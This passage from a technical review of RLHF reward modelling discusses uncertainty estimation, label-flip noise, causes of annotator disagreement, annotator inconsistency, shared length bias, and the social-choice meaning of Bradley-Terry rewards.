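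Both columns fall once there are more than 40 candidates. Going from 40 to 128 lowered scores by about 50 points, ten times as much as pessimism raised them. A larger pool contains better responses, but also more responses whose rewards the model overestimates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calculates that, in a simple setting with normally distributed rewards, even a selector that knew the true rewards would improve only in proportion to roughly √(2 log N), from 1.9 standard deviations above average with 20 candidates to 2.6 with 128. One of the extra penalties, based on the Wasserstein distance from the original model, helped far more than pessimism here. It scored between 342 and 387 without any lower bounds.

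The lower bounds also have a technical flaw because they depend on an arbitrary zero point for the features. Adding the same vector to the features of every response leaves reward gaps and label probabilities unchanged, but it changes the standard errors of individual rewards by different amounts, so the rule may pick a different response. Measuring each candidate's reward relative to that of a fixed reference response to the same prompt would avoid this, because the added vector cancels in the difference.

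### Ensembles, dropout and Bayesian methods

Most work on uncertain rewards gets its error bars in other ways. *RewardUQ* compares four methods, which appear first in the table.

| Method | Source of the error bar | Treatment of label errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | Spread of 20 small networks on top of one language model | Bradley–Terry choice noise only |
| Ensemble of adapters | Spread of eight lightly fine-tuned versions of a language model | Bradley–Terry choice noise only |
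| DPO with dropout | Spread over 20 runs, each with a random part of the last layer switched off | Bradley–Terry choice noise only |
| Bayesian linear head | Curvature of the loss around the best weights | Bradley–Terry choice noise only |
| Gaussian reward | A fitted variance for each response | Adjustable noise, no flips |
| Conformal intervals | Spread of recorded scores around the predictions | Interval covers wrong scores too |
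| Liu and colleagues | Fisher information | Sharpness by annotator context, no flips |

None of the four methods in *RewardUQ* represents label error. Its appendix states the assumption that a fixed reward function produces the labels through the Bradley–Terry model, which accounts for all their randomness. If annotators flip 20% of labels, the flips compress the estimated rewards, and all four methods put error bars around those compressed estimates.

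The problem is clearest in ensembles. Suppose 20 models differ only in their random starting points, and each fits a single reward gap to the 100 labels from earlier. All 20 would settle on 0.99, so their spread would be zero. Large networks do reach different solutions, which makes their spread a useful warning about unfamiliar responses. But the spread measures how much the training data leave undetermined, and flipped labels that every member has learned from do not increase it predictably. Dropout has a further weakness, because its spread depends partly on how much of the layer the developer switches off.

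The Bayesian linear head is closest to the Fisher-information approach. Its reward is also linear in fixed features, but every annotator's sharpness is 1 and a prior keeps the weights small. To save computation, *RewardUQ* omits the factor σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) that weights each comparison's information. This factor is at most 0.25, so where the data outweigh the prior, omitting it makes the standard error at most half as large as it should be, and exactly half only if the two responses in every pair have equal rewards. The bounds then extend only half of that reduced standard error on either side. They may work well for ranking responses by uncertainty, but they are much narrower than 95% intervals.

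*RewardUQ* trained the methods on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better on UltraFeedback. Starting from a language model already tuned to predict preferences mattered more than the choice of method, especially for the two methods that keep the language model fixed. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was usually within 10 percentage points.

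Such calibration tests cannot detect flips if the test labels contain them at the same rate. The Bradley–Terry estimate of 0.99 predicts that 72.8% of labels will favour the better response, and 72.8% do. The test for the bounds is also lenient, since it penalises bounds only when the observed frequency falls outside them. Bounds that allow any probability from 0 to 1 would get a perfect score.

Models that give each response its own reward variance come somewhat closer to modelling label error, but *RewardUQ* does not test them. A large variance pulls the predicted preference towards 50%, much as low sharpness does. In a simulation with five votes per pair, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* recovered the means and spreads of the rewards best when it added labels on single responses. But this variance describes how much judgements vary, so it does not shrink with more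 data. It also does not limit how strongly labels can agree, because a large enough gap between rewards still produces near-certain labels.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which needs numerical scores for single responses. The model predicts a range for each score, and a separate calibration set determines how wide the ranges must be to contain, say, 95% of the recorded scores. This coverage guarantee requires no particular noise model, but it applies to the score that an annotator would record, including any mistake. If annotators score a good response as 0 in 20% of cases and as 1 in the rest, a 95% range must include both values, even after a million ratings. A wide range can be a reason not to trust a score during reinforcement learning, but the width does not measure how well the data determine the reward.

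The Bayesian head would be the easiest of the four methods in *RewardUQ* to adapt to flips. The developer would fit the head with the forward-corrected loss and weight each comparison by its information under the flip model. For the pair with a gap of 2, that weight is 0.020, compared with 0.198 in the Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same labels, so the standard error would be about three times as large. The developer would still need to get the flip rate and its margin of error from golden questions or another outside source.

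## When is disagreement something other than error?

Flip models and Dawid–Skene assume that annotators share one reward, or one correct answer per pair, and sometimes fail to report it. That assumption fails when annotators have different values, understand "helpful" differently, or have no settled preference, or when a prompt has several sensible readings. A noise model can fit such data well, but the reward it estimates may describe only some of the annotators.

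### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues read contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out why people had disagreed. They drew up a list of ten causes in four classes from 100 pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
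| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken responses | 14% | 24% |

One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. In the first response, the model described itself as robust and scalable, while in the second it printed a database prompt and waited for a command. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got answers of 356 and 53 words. Neither case seems to have a single correct label. Differences in values are clearest in the refusals. For example, in one response the model lists acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, and in the other it objects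 to the idea.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their list of ten causes cannot establish this, because it has no category for careless or accidental labels. The errors in the last row are in the responses, and annotators may have missed them or weighed them differently. Most pairs of responses also differ in length or format, so a misclick would probably be classified as a disagreement about style. Classifying some pairs that annotators agreed on in the same way would show whether these differences are more common where annotators disagree.

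### Do reward models notice contested pairs?

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models from Llama 3 8B and tested whether they could detect pairs on which annotators had strongly opposed preferences. For the Bradley–Terry models, a small reward gap counted as a sign of disagreement. The detection score is the probability that a contested pair ranks as more contested than an uncontested one, so guessing scores 0.5.

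| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance for each response | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The Bradley–Terry models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every annotator's label. One likely reason is that a small reward gap is the right prediction both for a pair that splits people evenly and for two responses that everyone finds equally good. Strong opposing preferences usually require responses that differ visibly, and a reward model may well give such pairs larger gaps than it gives near-duplicates.

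Models that predict a spread as well as an average did better without losing much accuracy. They were also trained on more information, either the strength of each preference or the individual scores. A score of 0.65 is still modest. An AI judge was no more cautious than the Bradley–Terry models. On MultiPref it picked a winner in 74% of contested pairs and 73% of pairs on which annotators agreed.

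### Three populations with the same labels

No reward model can learn from single labels whether a population is divided or merely noisy. Suppose everyone shares one reward and flips 20% of labels, so that the first response gets a share 0.2 + 0.6σ(Δ) of the votes. In a second population nobody flips a label, but 20% of people have exactly the opposite values, and a gap of Δ for the majority is a gap of −Δ for them. The share is then

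0.8σ(Δ) + 0.2σ(−Δ) = 0.2 + 0.6σ(Δ).

In a third population, 60% of people share the reward, while the other 40% have no preference and toss a coin because the form requires an answer. This gives a share of 0.6σ(Δ) + 0.4 × ½, the same as in the other two populations. Because the three populations match on every pair, collecting more single labels would never separate them, but other kinds of data do. The table uses a reward gap of Δ = 2, except in the row with three responses.

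| What the developer observes | Unanimous, 20% of labels flipped | 20% hold opposite values | 40% have no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring the first response | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Two people disagree | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| One person, asked twice, gives different answers | 40% | 21% | 33% |
| Choice among rewards of 2, 0 and −2: middle one chosen | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| "No preference" chosen, if the form allows it | 0% | 0% | 40% |

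The row with three responses assumes that a flip rate of 20% comes from guessing 40% of the time. People who guess choose the middle response as often as any other, whereas people whose values are opposite to the majority's choose the response the majority likes least.

A forward correction with ε = 0.2 estimates a reward gap of 2 for all three populations. This is right for the first, but in the other two the average gap across people is only 1.2, and in the second a fifth of the people would prefer the other response. Recording who gave each label doesn't necessarily help if the noise model is wrong. Crowd-BT would give the dissenting fifth a reliability near zero and reverse their labels, so their votes would count in favour of the majority's reward.

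Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that each person labels one pair. Under these assumptions, the distribution of weights cannot be identified from the labels, even with infinitely many people. Their proof uses a population in which half the people have weights β and half have −β, so the labels for every pair split evenly whatever β is. Labels can still show which way a population leans on average.

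The distribution of people's preference weights is identifiable when they choose the best of three responses, by a theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics. The theorem requires enough variety in the responses, weights unrelated to which responses a person sees, and a distribution without extremely heavy tails. Its guarantee holds only with unlimited data. In a simulation with one choice per user and two groups with exactly opposite personalities, a method that infers each user's type predicted the groups' preferences with 58% accuracy from three-way choices, compared with 52% and 55% from two-way choices. Models trained with the true types reached 76% and 77%.

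Many two-way labels from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features. With the 2,048 features that Liu, Lu and Sun used on PRISM, each person would have to label at least 2,048 pairs, but the participants labeled only about 28 each.

Developers need less information if they only want to know how much people's preferences differ. Two labels from the same person are enough, even if the labels are about different pairs of responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method that minimises an average loss, including ordinary reward modelling and DPO, can learn the variance of rewards across people from anonymous labels.

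### What repeated labels can separate

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, derive a measure that does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. It is the rate at which two different people disagree about a pair minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves. With answers coded as +1 or −1, this difference equals half the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. In the table it is zero for the noisy population and about 19 percentage points for the divided one. For Dsouza and Kovatchev's students it is about 7 points, which suggests that at least some of their disagreement was stable.

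The measure assumes that a person's first and second answers are linked only by their underlying views. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it will look more settled than they are. Estimating the measure for a single pair also takes a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations used 512 ordinary labels per pair and up to 64 repeats, so a developer would have to pool many pairs.

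Stable disagreement can be a mistake. A person who has misread the instructions and answers backwards gives the same wrong answer each time. People who take "helpful" to mean "informative" will also consistently disagree with those who take it to mean "emotionally supportive", even if they have the same values. To detect this, a developer could rewrite the prompt or the criterion more precisely and ask again, which should reduce disagreement due to wording but not disagreement due to values.

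### Contradictory scores from one person

Some people may have no preference to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, draw on survey research from 1964 by Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same policy question months apart were almost unrelated. They distinguish four types of response:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Proposed treatment |
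|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine preference | A real view | Mostly stable over time and across wordings | Train on it |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | Changes with the wording | Improve the question |
| Non-attitude | No view | Changes from one occasion to the next | Drop it or reduce its weight |
| Measurement artifact | A misread task or a different reading of the criterion | Illogical scores, or differences between groups | Fix the question or screen annotators |

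Ghafouri and colleagues measured how common inconsistency is by comparing scores that the same annotator gave to similar prompts. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. This happened in 136 of 683 cases (20%) in PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, and in 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is.

Both figures include many differences that aren't contradictions. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 PRISM cases, but the responses were also identical in only 65. In the other 70, the annotator scored two different answers, which may have deserved different scores. Similarly, the 673 PluriHarms cases come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher harm score in four of these pairs. About 82 of the 240 inconsistencies came from the three equivalent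 pairs, and 31 came from annotators who gave the higher score to the prompt expected to be less harmful in the other four. The remaining inconsistencies, roughly half of the 240, must have come from annotators who rated the more harmful prompt as more harmful, as expected.

The equivalent pairs are better evidence. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of those cases, and one annotator gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. In a small additional survey with minimal wording changes, about 13% of annotators were inconsistent.

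PRISM also contains 44 cases in which an annotator gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One annotator gave the reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. They selected only cases with different scores, so these proportions don't show how often inconsistency occurs. Context may explain some of the differences. An annotator gave 100 and 50 to the reply "You're welcome! I'm happy I could provide some useful tips", perhaps because the tips had been better in one conversation than in the other.

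None of these figures translates directly into a flip rate for preference labels, because a bad day that lowers all of someone's scores equally doesn't change which of two responses they prefer.

### Does filtering remove error or a point of view?

In PluriHarms, harm ratings from the more consistent half of annotators averaged 13.2 points higher than those from the less consistent half. Discarding the less consistent half would therefore raise the mean rating by about 6.6 points. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping the same number of annotators at random would also change some close verdicts, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes.

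They interpret the pattern as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent annotators. The scale could also explain it. Someone who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 can never give two prompts scores 15 points apart, while someone who carefully gives one prompt 60 and a slightly worse one 80 counts as inconsistent. A filter based on similar prompts would then favour strict annotators over those who make finer distinctions.

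Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent annotators doesn't seem to disproportionately exclude an obvious social group. But it does remove people who see less harm, and their view is part of what the developer set out to measure when training a model on what to refuse. A fairer test would compare annotators with similar average ratings and use exact repeats. If the lenient ones still contradicted themselves more often, filtering would be easier to defend. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

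### Errors that everyone shares

Agreement can be as misleading as disagreement when annotators share a bias. Suppose three annotators each independently choose the longer response 90% of the time, regardless of quality, and the longer response is better in 60% of pairs. Any two annotators will agree on 82% of pairs. If the developer codes the labels as "first" and "second" and shuffles the order, the Dawid–Skene model will treat the longer response as the correct answer, because that best explains the agreement. It will estimate each annotator's accuracy at 90%, when the true figure is 58%.

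The model then assigns a unanimous vote a 99.9% posterior probability of being right, but such votes are right 60% of the time. With five such annotators, the posterior rises to 99.998% while accuracy stays at 60%. An annotator who always identified the better response would match the model's "correct" answer only 60% of the time, so the model would give that person's vote less than a fifth of the weight of a biased annotator's.

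Recoding the labels can expose the habit of choosing longer answers. If the developer records "longer" and "shorter" instead, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls from 0.64 to zero. But the labels can't show whether the habit is a mistake. That takes an outside check, such as having experts verify the facts or including pairs in which one response is a copy of the other with padding added.

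In real data, preferences about response length reflect both a shared bias and individual taste. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that annotators favour longer responses overall, but length was the most common cause of disagreement in their study. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) covers versions of the Dawid–Skene model that first sort annotators into groups. Grouping can help when only some annotators share an error, but not when all of them make it.

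### One reward as a summary

Researchers who keep a single latent reward can reply that it doesn't have to be the truth about each pair. A developer who releases one model to everyone needs some summary of what people prefer, and the Bradley–Terry fit provides one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited labels and a freely fitted reward for each response, the model ranks responses by how often they would beat a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda rule from voting theory, and it tends to favour compromises.

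Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 55% of the time. B beats A 45% of the time and always beats C, so it wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest reward. But if the developer first replaces the votes on each pair with the majority label, A wins both its contests and gets the highest reward. Taking majority labels before training therefore changes the voting rule as well as the amount of noise.

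Ghafouri and colleagues discuss a second reply, that noise models can be extended to fit any pattern in the data, for instance by adding parameters for annotators and items. They answer that a missing preference, an unclear question and a real conflict of values call for different actions, so giving each a parameter isn't enough. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is more cautious and fits a scale to preference data without assuming that the scale measures annotation noise.

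The reply about summaries seems sound when a developer only wants to predict how the next group of similar annotators will vote, since all three populations in the earlier example give the same prediction. It is weaker when the developer corrects the rewards for error and then trains a model to maximise them. The correction turns a 73% majority into a reward gap of 2, which corresponds to 88% support without flips, but the divided population does not have that extra support.
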